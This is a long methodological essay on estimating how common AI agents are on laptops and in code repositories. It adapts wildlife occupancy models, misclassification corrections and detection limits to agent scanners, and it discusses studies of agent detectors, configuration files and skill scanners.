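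A team can report ψ_d and add a statement about the rest. Without any assumption, total prevalence could be anywhere from ψ_d to 100%. If u is the share of affected laptops that have only undetectable agents, then

total prevalence = ψ_d / (1−u)

When ψ_d is 40%, total prevalence is 44% if u is 10%, 53% if u is 25%, and 80% if u is 50%. The scans contain no information about u, so the team has to choose a value, explain the choice, and let readers substitute their own. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy similarly recommend that estimates from incomplete lists include a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the estimated total changes as the identifying assumption fails by different amounts.

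A better way to estimate how many laptops have agents that the scans missed is to limit the random inspection described earlier to laptops that the scans didn't flag. In the example of commercial products and scripts, five scans flag 280 of the 1,000 laptops. If technicians thoroughly examine a random 100 of the other 720, they will find agents on about 17. Estimated prevalence is then 28% + 0.17 × 72%, or about 40%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 46%. This calculation requires no model of how p varies, and it includes agents that the scanner can't detect, provided that the technicians can.

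### Is the correction worth its cost?

When some agents are harder to detect than others, the occupancy model can be biased by an amount the team can't estimate from its data, so repeat scans may not be worth the effort. Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly argued in their 2013 paper that ignoring missed detections can be better than trying to correct for them. They had studied birds in patches of Australian woodland surrounded by pine plantations, and reviewers had told them to use occupancy models. When they did, the fitted occupancy of the yellow-rumped thornbill swung between zero and one from survey to survey.

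Welsh and colleagues then simulated surveys based on that study, with 55 sites and two visits to each. In one case the model's assumptions held, in another very few sites were occupied, and in a third detection depended on how many birds lived at a site. In the third case, true occupancy was the same everywhere, but the model's estimates tended to rise with the age of the plantation. An analysis that ignored missed detections was about as biased and had less random error.

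Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2014), in *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous*, reran the simulations and added others. They agreed that the naive estimate had the smaller error in the first case, where occupancy was 40% and p ranged from 0.42 to 0.64. They then raised occupancy to 80% and lowered p to between 0.14 and 0.27. The naive estimate is about 30% in both cases, so an analyst can't tell them apart from that figure alone. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) errors in percentage points, with two visits per site.

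| Sites | Method | 40% occupied, higher p | 80% occupied, lower p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Occupancy model | 22 | 27 |
| 55 | Naive estimate | 13 | 52 |
| 165 | Occupancy model | 10 | 21 |
| 165 | Naive estimate | 10 | 52 |

Larger samples made the occupancy model more accurate but did almost nothing for the naive estimate when p was low.

Guillera-Arroita and colleagues also explained the result about bird numbers. In the patches where detection was hardest, the original simulation gave more than a fifth of occupied sites a detection probability below 0.05 and gave other sites a high probability. Even in those patches, the occupancy model's typical error was slightly smaller, at 17 points against 18. With 165 sites and less extreme variation around the same averages, its typical error was 9 points against 14.

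Some of the original complaints were about software. In 120 of 5,000 simulations, Welsh and colleagues had estimated zero occupancy at every site, even though surveyors had detected birds at some of them. Guillera-Arroita and colleagues showed that a correct fit can't produce this result, and they did not get it with another program. They also pointed out that the naive analysis had used data from both visits, so it still required repeating the survey.

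Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2015) agreed in a short rejoinder, *Adjusting for One Issue while Ignoring Others Can Make Things Worse*, that surveyors should not simply ignore imperfect detection. But they maintained that their example disproved any general rule that surveyors should correct for it, and that more examples of correction working could not restore the rule. Surveyors can't tell from the data whether missed detections are the only source of error, so they can't tell whether the correction has helped.

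In a large sample, if p varies only between units and prevalence is the same for all of them, the two-scan formula always gives a corrected estimate between the naive estimate and the truth. Uneven detectability can therefore make the correction too small, but it can't make the corrected estimate worse than the naive one. If p is 0 for some units and 1 for the rest, the two estimates are equal. Other problems, such as employees removing agents partway through a survey, can push the corrected estimate above the truth, and the warning from Welsh and colleagues applies in those cases.

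They are also right about comparisons between groups. In the example of engineers and other staff, prevalence was 40% in both groups, but the model estimated 20% for engineers and 34% for other staff. The naive estimates would be 13% and 28%, so correcting for misses reduces the false difference only from 15 percentage points to 14.

Whether to correct an estimate of overall prevalence for missed agents depends mainly on sample size. If prevalence is 40% and the detection probability p is 0.3 per scan on every laptop, two scans give a naive estimate that is 20 percentage points too low on average. With 1,000 laptops, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about five points, so the correction is clearly worth making. With 55 laptops, it is about 21 points, and the naive and corrected estimates are about equally poor.

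## Correcting for false alarms

Scanners also flag some laptops that have no agent. The basic occupancy model handles these false alarms poorly because it assumes that any laptop with even one hit has an agent, and that every zero in that laptop's history is a miss.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 laptops have an agent, and a survey scans every laptop ten times. Each scan has a 0.3 probability of detecting an agent on a laptop that has one, and a 0.02 probability of flagging a laptop that doesn't. The probability that all ten scans of an agent-free laptop find nothing is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. The survey will therefore falsely flag about 165 of the 900 agent-free laptops at least once, more than the 100 that have an agent.

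| Scans per laptop | Flagged, with an agent | Flagged, without one | Naive estimate | Basic model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 18 | 5% | none |
| 5 | 83 | 86 | 17% | 28% |
| 10 | 97 | 165 | 26% | 33% |
| 20 | 100 | 299 | 40% | 44% |

If f is the false-alarm probability per scan, K scans falsely flag an agent-free laptop with probability 1 − (1−f)^K. Royle and Link (2006) point out in *Generalized site occupancy models allowing for false positive and false negative errors* that the naive estimate therefore approaches 100% as the number of scans grows. The basic model overestimates by even more. Most falsely flagged laptops have only one hit, so after ten scans the model estimates p at about 0.15 instead of 0.3, and then adds laptops to account for agents the scans supposedly missed.

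This example assumes that false alarms occur at random, but many recur because a program that resembles an agent in one scan will usually resemble one in the next. Such a program might be flagged in all five scans (1 1 1 1 1), just as a busy agent would be, so repeat scans can't expose the error.

### Programs that behave like agents

Canale and Soulis tested how easily a detector misclassifies such programs. They call two programs behavioural twins if they start the same processes and make connections in the same pattern, but differ in what they are or which service they contact. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both the same way. If only one is an agent, the detector either misses it or raises a false alarm on the other.

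For their bench, Canale and Soulis made three harmless twins by pointing agent scripts at services unrelated to AI: two code-package registries and Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's cloud services. Five of the other six harmless workloads were ordinary developer tasks, such as installing a package. The sixth was a script aimed at a weakness in their own program, Agent Detector.

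The study compared Agent Detector with two behavioural rules. The interpreter rule flags a program such as Python or Node.js if it has an encrypted web connection open and has started a command shell. The any-program rule applies the same test to all software. These are the results with an ordinary user's rights, taking the majority outcome of five runs.

| Detector | Agents caught (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) | AI components flagged (of 3) |
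|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Any-program rule | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both rules flagged all three twins and a package installation. On the workstation, the any-program rule also flagged a code editor and explorer.exe, the program that runs the Windows desktop. That rule could therefore flag almost any Windows laptop whose owner has opened a command prompt.

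Agent Detector avoided these errors because it checks which service a program contacts. But an earlier version flagged one of the nine harmless workloads, a script that had only inherited a setting containing the address of an AI service. The developers changed the rule after this, so the final result of zero false alarms doesn't show how Agent Detector handles software it hasn't been tested on.

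Nine workloads are also very few. Even if the team had drawn them at random, no false alarms in nine would be compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 34%, and four in nine with any rate from 14% to 79%. But the researchers chose the workloads, including how many would be twins. The bench is good evidence about which programs each kind of detector gets wrong. For example, the behavioural rules caught an agent that used an unlisted relay to reach its model, and Agent Detector missed it. The bench doesn't give a false-alarm rate for an office. To measure one, Canale and Soulis propose a silent trial on a group of employees' machines.

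The three AI components in the last column of the table were a process that loads software for running models, an MCP server with no agent attached, and a script that queries a model but has no tools. Canale and Soulis want their program to report these, so they left them out of its accuracy figures, but all three would be false alarms in a count of agents with write or execution privileges. A team could remove them by counting only the program's "probable agent" reports, which require both a model connection and a shell. But that count would also miss two of the 12 agents, the intermittent one and one that worked through a browser.

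### Correcting a single scan

A team can correct the result of a single scan if it knows the scan's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of units with an agent that the scan flags, which for a single scan is the detection probability p. Specificity is the share of units without an agent that the scan leaves unflagged, or 1 − f.

The flagged units consist of correct hits and false alarms:

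flagged share = sensitivity × ψ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − ψ)

Collecting the terms that contain ψ gives

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + ψ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and therefore

ψ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) presented for medical tests. When specificity is 1, it reduces to the flagged share divided by p.

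In bench tests, the interpreter rule had a sensitivity of 9/12, or 0.75, and a specificity of 5/9, or 0.56. If it flagged half of a company's laptops, the estimated prevalence would be (0.5 − 0.444) / 0.306, or 18%. If it flagged fewer than 44%, the estimate would be negative, because with that specificity the rule should flag 44% of laptops even in a company with no agents.

A negative estimate doesn't mean that prevalence is zero. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that no true prevalence could have produced the observed share with those values of sensitivity and specificity, and they advise against using such combinations. Sampling error can also push an estimate slightly below zero when agents are rare. If the estimate is clearly negative, the team should recheck the specificity value it used.

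The specificity is almost certainly wrong for laptops, because the bench scored individual workloads and a laptop runs many programs at once. The test machine had a median of 352 processes. If a rule wrongly flagged one harmless process in 1,000, independently of the others, it would falsely flag 30% of such machines. Zhang and colleagues had a similar mismatch when correcting the results of their check on a food-ordering agent. They measured sensitivity as a share of recurring problems, but the formula requires a share of conversational turns, so they present the result only as a rough illustration. The 18% above should also be treated as a rough illustration.

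The formula also magnifies errors when its denominator is small. With a denominator of 0.306, a one-percentage-point error in the flagged share changes the prevalence estimate by more than three points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small denominators make the correction unstable. If a scanner flags laptops with and without agents equally often, the denominator is zero and the scan contains no information about prevalence.

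### Why specificity matters most when agents are rare

When few laptops have agents, nearly all laptops can produce a false alarm and only a few can produce a correct hit. A small error in specificity can then change the estimate more than a large error in sensitivity. In the table below, the true sensitivity is 0.75 and the true specificity is 0.99, but the team uses the wrong value for one of them.

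| What the team assumes | Estimate if 2% have an agent | Estimate if 60% have an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 2.0% | 60% |
| Specificity of 1.00 | 3.3% | 61% |
| Specificity of 0.98 | 0.7% | 59% |
| Sensitivity of 0.60 | 2.5% | 75% |
| Sensitivity of 0.90 | 1.7% | 50% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan–Gladen estimator to language models that grade other models' answers. Their variance formula shows the same pattern. Write F for the flagged share of n scanned units, Sp for specificity measured on m₀ agent-free units, and Se for sensitivity measured on m₁ units with agents. Then

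variance = [F(1−F)/n + (1−ψ)² × Sp(1−Sp)/m₀ + ψ² × Se(1−Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

(1−ψ)² multiplies the uncertainty about specificity, and ψ² multiplies the uncertainty about sensitivity. At a prevalence (ψ) of 2%, these factors are 0.96 and 0.0004. The 18% estimate above, with 1,000 laptops scanned, has a standard error of 45 percentage points. About 96% of its variance comes from measuring specificity on only nine workloads.

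Edwards and colleagues give the example of a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had checked the test on 221 infected people but only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate would have been 5.7% if none of the 32 had tested positive, and below zero if two had.

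A team looking for rare agents should therefore test its scanner mainly on laptops known to have none. With the correct values in the table and a prevalence of 2%, the formula gives the smallest variance when the team tests about 11 agent-free laptops for every laptop with an agent. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of around ten cases of each kind and using the results to decide how many of the remaining cases should be of each kind. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, ten agent-free laptops would usually produce no false alarms, so a survey of rare agents needs a larger pilot. Even if a scanner flags none of 300 agent-free laptops, its false-alarm rate could be about 1%.

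Specificity can also differ between groups of employees. Suppose 5% of engineers' laptops and 5% of sales laptops have an agent, and the scan's sensitivity is 0.75 for both groups. If specificity is 0.90 for engineers, who run more software that resembles agents, and 0.99 for sales staff, the scan will flag about 13% of engineers' laptops and 5% of sales laptops. Edwards and colleagues recommend correcting each group's estimate separately, using that group's own sensitivity and specificity where they differ.

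### Occupancy models that allow false alarms

With repeat scans, a team can try to estimate the false-alarm probability along with prevalence and detection. Royle and Link extended the basic model by letting units without the species produce hits too. For a laptop with y hits in K scans, the probability of its detection history is

ψ × p^y × (1−p)^(K−y) + (1−ψ) × f^y × (1−f)^(K−y)

Setting f to zero gives the basic model. The opening example shows how the pattern of hits can reveal false alarms. The expected results after ten scans are as follows.

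| Hits in ten scans | Laptops with an agent | Laptops without one | What the team sees | Share with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 735 | 738 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 12 | 150 | 162 | 7% |
| 2 | 23 | 14 | 37 | 63% |
| 3 or more | 62 | 1 | 63 | 99% |

Far more laptops have one hit than a single detection probability can explain. The extended model accounts for the excess with a false-alarm probability of 0.02 and correctly estimates prevalence at 10%.

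In Royle and Link's simulations, true occupancy was 60%, the detection probability was 0.6, and surveyors visited each site five times. A false-alarm probability of 0.05 raised the basic model's average estimate to 70%, and 0.10 raised it to 78%. The extended model averaged 60% in both cases. It was much less reliable when detection was poor, and its estimates had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points with 100 sites, a detection probability of 0.4 and a false-alarm probability of 0.10.

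The extended model also has two solutions that fit any data equally well. In Royle and Link's example, 80% of sites are occupied, and surveyors detect the species on 70% of visits to those sites and falsely report it on 40% of visits to unoccupied sites. The data would be the same if 20% of sites were occupied, with a detection rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 70%. Royle and Link choose between the solutions by assuming that detections are more likely at occupied sites, which is reasonable for any useful scanner.

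A harder problem is that hits on rarely detected agents can look just like false alarms. In the example, the 900 laptops with a 2% chance of a hit per scan might have no agents, or they might all have home-made agent scripts that each scan finds 2% of the time. The data would be identical, but prevalence would be 10% in the first case and 100% in the second.

The same doubt applies to Royle and Link's results for the common yellowthroat, a songbird. Observers visited 50 roadside stops 11 times. The basic model estimated occupancy at 72%. The extended model fitted far better and estimated 36%, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. But the fit would have been the same if the birds used every stop and observers seldom noticed them at most of the stops. Miller et al. cite this confusion as one reason the model has often failed in practice.

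### Why the models need confirmed detections

Miller et al. solved the problem by adding some detections that can't be false. In one version of their model, surveyors use a single method and class some of its detections as certain. Each scan then has three possible results: no detection, an uncertain detection or a certain detection. The model uses b for the probability that a detection at an occupied site is certain.

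| | No hit | Uncertain hit | Certain hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Laptop without an agent** | 1−f | f | 0 |
| **Laptop with an agent** | 1−p | p(1−b) | pb |

For laptops, a certain hit might be a log entry that shows a program calling a language model and then running the command the model returned. If the laptops with one hit had hard-to-find agents, some of their hits would be certain. The table shows zero certain hits for these laptops, so their hits are false alarms, which are never certain.

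In the other version, surveyors add a second method that never gives false alarms, such as a technician's inspection. This version needs at least three surveys per unit across the two methods, but surveyors can use the second method on only some units if those units are representative. In the example, technicians could inspect a random 20 of the 162 laptops with one hit. They would expect to find agents on one or two if the rest are false alarms, and on all 20 if the laptops have hard-to-find scripts.

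In Miller et al.'s trial with broadcast frog calls, the basic model overestimated occupancy by nearly 80%. Both new versions of the model were highly accurate once a small portion of the true detections were classed as certain. In their simulations, keeping the uncertain detections also worked better than discarding them and fitting the basic model to the certain ones.

A study of three frog species at 124 sites around a canal in Maryland treated loud choruses and frogs that were caught and identified as certain detections. For pickerel frogs, the estimated false-alarm probability was only 0.027, yet allowing for it cut estimated occupancy by more than half. The AIC scores of the models with and without false alarms differed by just 0.3, too little to favor either model. A team therefore shouldn't drop the false-alarm term merely because the simpler model fits about as well.

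False alarms also change how a team should design its survey. Clement (2016), in *Designing occupancy studies when false-positive detections occur*, found that when surveyors class some detections as certain, the design needs more repeat surveys than the basic model would suggest. Adding a second method was inefficient if every assumption held, but it could improve estimates if detection varied between units or planners had misjudged the probability of detection. Since both problems are likely with agents, some inspections seem worth doing.

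### How often traces in repositories are wrong

Khosravani and Mockus checked their census of coding agents by labelling 495 detections by hand. They report precision, the share of detections that are correct.

| Trace | October 2025 data | April 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | 100% of 92 | 100% of 92 |
| Signature in the commit message | 75.0% of 80 | 90.5% of 95 |
| Suffix or pattern in the author's name | 78.9% of 38 | 86.8% of 38 |
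| Configuration file | not checked | 92.0% of 50 |

The most precise trace missed nearly all of Claude Code's known commits, while the looser searches produced more false matches. A search for authors displayed as "Claude" picked up people with that name, and an early search for "codex" matched ordinary projects that used the word. The 92% figure for configuration files is the share of files that really belonged to the agent. At least 63.6% of the 21,078 projects with a Claude file actually used Claude, since that share also had commits with Claude's marks.

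These percentages can't simply be multiplied by the census totals. Khosravani and Mockus labelled about 30 commits for some agents and eight for others, regardless of how many commits each agent had made, so the pooled figures don't describe a typical commit. The percentages also describe commits rather than projects. If one human commit in 10,000 matched a search by mistake, a project with 5,000 human commits would have a 39% chance of at least one false match, because each commit adds another chance of error.

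Precision also depends on prevalence. A scanner with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.99 has a precision of 60% when 2% of laptops have an agent, and 99% when 60% do. A team therefore can't use the precision measured in a survey of a place where agents are more common.

False alarms also distort overlap estimates, because they usually appear in only one detector's results. The 76% estimate for the new GitHub projects scanned by Robbes and colleagues assumes that every trace was genuine. If a tenth of the projects found by only one detector were false alarms, the estimate would fall to 73%.

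### Choosing which flags to check

A team that measures precision on its own laptops doesn't need to know specificity. It can use

ψ = flagged share × precision / p

In the opening example, one scan flags 48 of 1,000 laptops, and thorough checks would confirm 30 of them, a precision of 62.5%. With a recall of 0.3, the estimated prevalence is 0.048 × 0.625 / 0.3, or 10%.

The team should check a random sample of the flagged laptops. Ten scans flag 262 laptops, and 37% of them have an agent. If technicians checked only the most suspicious ones, those with three or more hits, they would find agents on 99% of the laptops they checked. A random sample of 60 would give an estimate of the number of flagged laptops with agents that is correct on average, with a standard error of about 14.

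The team can get a more precise estimate from the same 60 checks by sampling each group separately. Checking laptops with three or more hits reveals little, because nearly all of them have agents. The team could therefore check 38 laptops with one hit, 16 with two and 6 with three or more, chosen at random within each group. It would then multiply each group's confirmed share by the group's size and add the results. This reduces the standard error to about 7 laptops.

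*Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* describes ACORN, a method that chooses which records an expert reviews. Software scores each recording or camera-trap record for how likely it is to contain a species. An occupancy model treats the scores as uncertain evidence, and once an expert has reviewed a record, their label replaces its score. ACORN then estimates how much each possible review would reduce uncertainty about which sites are occupied and what affects occupancy and detection. The expert reviews the most useful batch, and the cycle repeats.

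The researchers tested it on 50 bird species in sound recordings and 25 species in camera-trap images. They counted how many reviews were needed before the estimated occupancy probabilities nearly matched those from a model fitted to every human label. The table gives the median number of reviews across species. All three methods used the same occupancy model.

| Records reviewed | Sound recordings | Camera traps |
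|---|---|---|
| At random | 305 | 375 |
| Highest scores first | 130 | 125 |
| Chosen by ACORN | 35 | 50 |

Reviewing the highest-scoring records works fairly well because confirmed detections are rare and show that a site is occupied. But many of those reviews are redundant, since another clear recording from a site already known to be occupied adds little. *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys* estimates that, for the sound recordings, ACORN reduces an expert's work from 217 hours to 10 per species. The paper proposes stopping when no remaining record is likely to add much information, or when new labels have stopped changing the results.

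The comparison measures agreement with a model that treats every human label as correct, so it doesn't show how close either model is to the truth. Wildlife surveys also have many scored records per site, while a company may have only a few scans per laptop. A team using such a method should still check a random sample of laptops, including unflagged ones, to test the model's estimate.

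## What a clean scan of static files shows

A static artifact scan searches stored files, manifests, registries or code for signs of an agent, without monitoring running software. The timing of the scan hardly matters, because a settings file stays on the disk while the agent is idle.

A clean result rules out agents with write or execution privileges only if every such agent leaves a file, and the scanner searches the file's location and recognises its form. The file must also list the agent's privileges, and the list must match what the agent can do when it runs. There is evidence that each of these conditions sometimes fails.

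### Agents without a recognisable file

Some agents rarely leave a configuration file. Khosravani and Mockus found only four Aider configuration files in their December 2024 snapshot, although 355 developers had made commits under names that Aider had marked.

Cloud agents leave nothing on the laptop, and a home-made script is not on any list of known products. Canale and Soulis tried a detector that checked only for the program names of listed products, and it caught none of their 12 test agents. This result was certain in advance because they had built the agents as scripts, but the detector would also miss an employee's own script.

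Other agents leave files where the scanner doesn't check. Agent Detector reads configuration files in the user's profile, but many agents also accept a file such as .mcp.json inside a project folder, so the scanner misses MCP servers that a developer has set up for a single project. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) describes a toolkit that checks a fixed list of paths for four agents: Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity CLI. If none of the paths exists, those four have left no files in their usual places, but another agent could still be present.

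File names also change. The December 2024 snapshot contained no CLAUDE.md files or .claude folders, because Anthropic had not yet released Claude Code. By April 2026, 21,078 projects had at least one of the two. AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md, which hold instructions for other agents, appeared during the same 16 months. A scanner still using its 2024 list of names would have found none of these files.

Even a current list can be too short. In October 2026, Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, searched the top folders of 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars for AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. Zarzycki also counted several other instruction formats.

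| Files searched for | Repositories found | Share of all repositories | Share of those with any listed format |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md | 3,440 | 15% | 52% |
| AGENTS.md | 4,954 | 22% | 74% |
| Either | 6,006 | 26% | 90% |
| Any listed format | 6,652 | 29% | 100% |

The last column leaves out repositories whose developers use agents without any of these files, so it is not a detection probability. The shares apply only to popular projects. Among the 89 repositories with the most stars, 60% had one of the two main files.

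Developers also quickly changed which file they start with. From January to August 2025, 74% of new adopters started with CLAUDE.md, but since May 2026 only 17% have. Claude Code has also supported AGENTS.md since September 2026, so its users no longer need a CLAUDE.md file. A team that still searched only for CLAUDE.md would find a shrinking share of new adopters and might conclude that adoption was slowing.

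### Files without an agent

The opposite error is also common. Of the projects with Claude files, 63.6% also had commits with Claude's marks, but the other 7,671 did not. Their developers may use Claude without leaving marks, may have stopped using it, or may never have started.

The three uninstalled tools that had left folders on Canale and Soulis's workstation were Cursor, Ollama and Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent.

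The meaning of a file can also change. An earlier version of their catalogue reported a folder as left over from GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, which was not installed. The folder belonged to Copilot's code-editor version, which had started using the same location. Ordinary development software also writes to agent files. Zarzycki found 44 repositories where the development server of Next.js, a framework for building websites, had inserted a block of text for agents.

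These errors don't make a clean result less reliable, but they matter to a team that widens its search to miss fewer agents, because a wider search also picks up more leftovers.

### Files that leave out the privileges

An instruction file is rarely enough to establish what an agent can do. Zarzycki estimates that 78% of projects with these files prohibit something in them, but a rule against deleting data doesn't remove the agent's ability to delete it. Settings files are more useful because they can list the commands an agent may run without approval. The agent may still be able to run an unlisted command if the user approves it.

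The files in an agent skill may reveal little about what an agent can do. A skill is a folder that an agent loads to learn a task. It contains a document of instructions, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. It can direct an agent to run commands, though it is not an agent itself. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the specification requires only a name and a description. MCP servers, by contrast, must declare each tool in a structured form, and an agent can't call a tool that the server doesn't declare. A server declaration that lists no write tools is therefore better evidence of no write access than a skill file that mentions none, though the code behind a tool described as read-only might still write.

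*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the declarations and contents of 6,309 skills from two online marketplaces. A language model read every file in each skill and inferred what the skill could make an agent do. It found evidence of the ability to run shell commands in half of the skills and to write files in 31%.

Authors may list the tools a skill uses, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header did so, so a scan of declarations would find nothing in the other 87%. The existing declarations were often wrong.

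| Declared tools compared with the skill's contents | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 166 | 22% |
| Leave something out | 300 | 39% |
| Include something unneeded | 147 | 19% |
| Both | 157 | 20% |

Fifty-nine percent of the declarations left something out, most often the ability to run shell commands or send data over the network. The format has no entry for access to passwords and other credentials.

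Earlier studies of phone apps and browser extensions found the opposite, that developers asked for more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. A phone blocks an app from using a permission it never requested, so leaving one out breaks the app. A skill's list only switches off confirmation prompts for the tools on it, and every other tool remains available.

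The 59% measures disagreement between authors and one scanner. Metano Labs, where three of the five researchers work, built that scanner. The researchers had no independent record of what each skill could do.

They also ran nearly all the skills in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Half could reach a shell, but they saw only about one in twelve use one. A single session exercises few of a skill's functions, so the low figure doesn't show that the static analysis was wrong. Some of the shell use may not have come from the skills. In a smaller group that also had a control run, the agent used a shell in every control run.

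The sandbox showed that some declarations were incomplete. Among the skills with declarations, it recorded 91 using an ability that their authors could have declared, and 54 of those used a kind of ability that their authors had not declared.

### Scanners that disagree about the same files

Scanners often disagree about agent skills, so a clean result from one scanner is not strong evidence. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw users. Of the skills flagged by any scanner, 82% were flagged by only one, and all three scanners flagged just 468 skills.

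*After the Party* (2026) reports a similar result for 61,990 OpenClaw skills. At least one of three scanners flagged 24,148 of them, and all three flagged 446. The scanner based on a language model was the only one to flag 15,874, so about two thirds of the flagged skills had clean results from the other two.

The scanners disagree largely because they look for different things. VirusTotal combines the results of antivirus programs, while SkillSpector, made by Nvidia, analyses a skill's instructions and declared abilities. Of 206 skills that ClawHub's own review judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector flagged 14. The review had used the scanners' results, so it isn't an independent check. Still, a clean SkillSpector result is poor evidence that a skill contains no malware.

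Scanners could also seem to disagree because they use different names for the same risk. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed this effect by translating the scanners' categories into a common set. Across 386 marketplace skills, 80% of the findings were still reported by only one scanner. The figure was 82% for 317 skills from a collection of known malicious ones, scanned with a partly different set of tools. For one skill that passes an access token to a script, one scanner reported a serious credential risk and recommended blocking the skill, another flagged only a lack of user warnings, and two approved it without mentioning the token.

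Several clean results are better than one if the scanners use different evidence. But Koc and colleagues point out that none of their three scanners fully records what happens when an agent runs a skill. All three could therefore miss the same behaviour and report a clean result.

The overlap between static and run-time analysis is not a reliable way to estimate how many risky skills both missed in Pandey and colleagues' data, because the two methods did not look for the same thing. Both flagged 978 skills as risky, static analysis alone flagged 1,653 and the run-time sandbox alone flagged 708. The overlap formula would add 1,197 missed skills, for a total of about 4,500, but only if both methods were looking for the same risks. Static analysis reported unvetted third-party components in 703 skills, for example, and the sandbox reported them in one.

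### A clean file scan on GitHub

We can use the two searches by Robbes and colleagues to estimate how often GitHub projects use coding agents even though a file scan finds no sign of them. The table covers only projects where the file search found nothing. Its estimates of use assume, as before, that the file search and the search of commits and pull requests miss agents independently.

| | New projects | Older projects |
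|---|---|---|
| Projects with no agent file | 5,114 | 108,902 |
| Of these, with marks in commits or pull requests | 1,510 (30%) | 15,015 (14%) |
| Of these, estimated to use an agent | 2,062 (40%) | 23,222 (21%) |

Among projects with a clean file scan, new ones are about twice as likely as older ones to use an agent, even though the scan detects an estimated 79% of the new projects that use agents and 45% of the older ones.

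The reason is that agents are so much more common in new projects. This is easiest to see with odds, the chance of an agent divided by the chance of none. A clean scan multiplies the odds by the chance that the scan misses an agent:

odds after a clean scan = odds before × (1−p)

For new projects, the odds before the scan are 0.76/0.24, or 3.2. A clean scan multiplies them by 0.21, which gives odds of 0.68, or a 40% chance. For older projects, the odds start at 0.33/0.67, or 0.49, and a clean scan multiplies them by 0.55, which gives 0.27, or a 21% chance. Detection is better in new projects, so a clean scan reduces their odds 2.6 times as much, but those odds start out 6.5 times as high as in older projects.

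To bring the chance down to 5%, a file scan would need to find 98% of the agents in new projects, or 89% in older ones.

The true chances may well be higher than 40% and 21%. In the .gitignore comparison, developers who hide their files also seemed to leave fewer marks in commits. Using the lower rates from that comparison raises the estimates to 51% and 28%. The true chances can't be much below 30% and 14%, because those shares of projects had visible marks in their history, though some of the marks may be false matches.

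### Why repeating the scan adds nothing

Scanning the same files again with the same scanner will give the same result, so the second scan provides no new information.

In the occupancy model, each repeat scan would count as a new chance to find the agent. With p = 0.45, five independent clean scans would reduce the chance that an older project uses an agent from 33% to 2.5%, but five clean runs of the same file search reduce it only to 21%.

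Scanners that use a language model can give different results for the same files. When Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 skills, 84% received the same verdict. Repeating a scan can average out this randomness, but it can't reveal an agent that left nothing in the files.

Scanning again is worthwhile after the files change or someone updates the scanner's list of names. An old result also becomes less reliable as people install new agents. If a clean scan leaves a 5% chance that a laptop has an agent, and 5% of agent-free laptops gain one each month, the chance a month later is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or nearly 10%, ignoring removals.

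### No agents in 300 units

A team may scan a random sample of 300 laptops and find nothing. That doesn't mean that prevalence is zero, but it does limit how high prevalence could be. If each laptop yields a hit with probability ψ × p, and there are no false alarms, the chance that all n laptops come back clean is

(1 − ψp)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper limit is the prevalence at which this chance falls to 5%:

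highest ψ = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / p, or roughly 3 / (n × p)

For 300 clean laptops, the limit depends on the detection probability as follows.

| Detection probability (p) | Highest prevalence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 0.79 (files in new GitHub projects) | 1.3% |
| 0.45 (files in older GitHub projects) | 2.2% |
| 0.375 (process scan of an intermittent agent) | 2.7% |
| 0.075 (the same, with the agent working a fifth of the time) | 13% |
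| 0.01 | 99% |

If p is unknown, a clean scan puts no useful limit on how common agents are. The scanner might find only one agent in a hundred, in which case every laptop could have one. For agents that a file scan can never detect, p is zero, so clean scans put no limit on how common they are, however many laptops are scanned.

Pandey and colleagues used this calculation to check their own scanner. They read every file of 140 randomly chosen skills that it had classified as harmless and found no threats, which gives an upper limit of 2.1% on the share of such skills that are threats. Across all 5,971 skills classified as harmless, that limit allows about 126 missed threats. The scanner flagged 338 skills, so up to roughly a quarter of all threats could be missing from its results. The limit assumes that the human readers caught every threat in the sample.

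### How veterinarians show that a disease is absent

Countries that export cattle often have to show that their herds are free of a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, explain that proving this absolutely would require testing every animal with a perfect test. Veterinarians instead test whether the disease could be present above a chosen level, called the design prevalence. They must fix that level in advance, along with the population, the period and what counts as a case. A team needs to specify the same last three in its written definition of prevalence before any scan.

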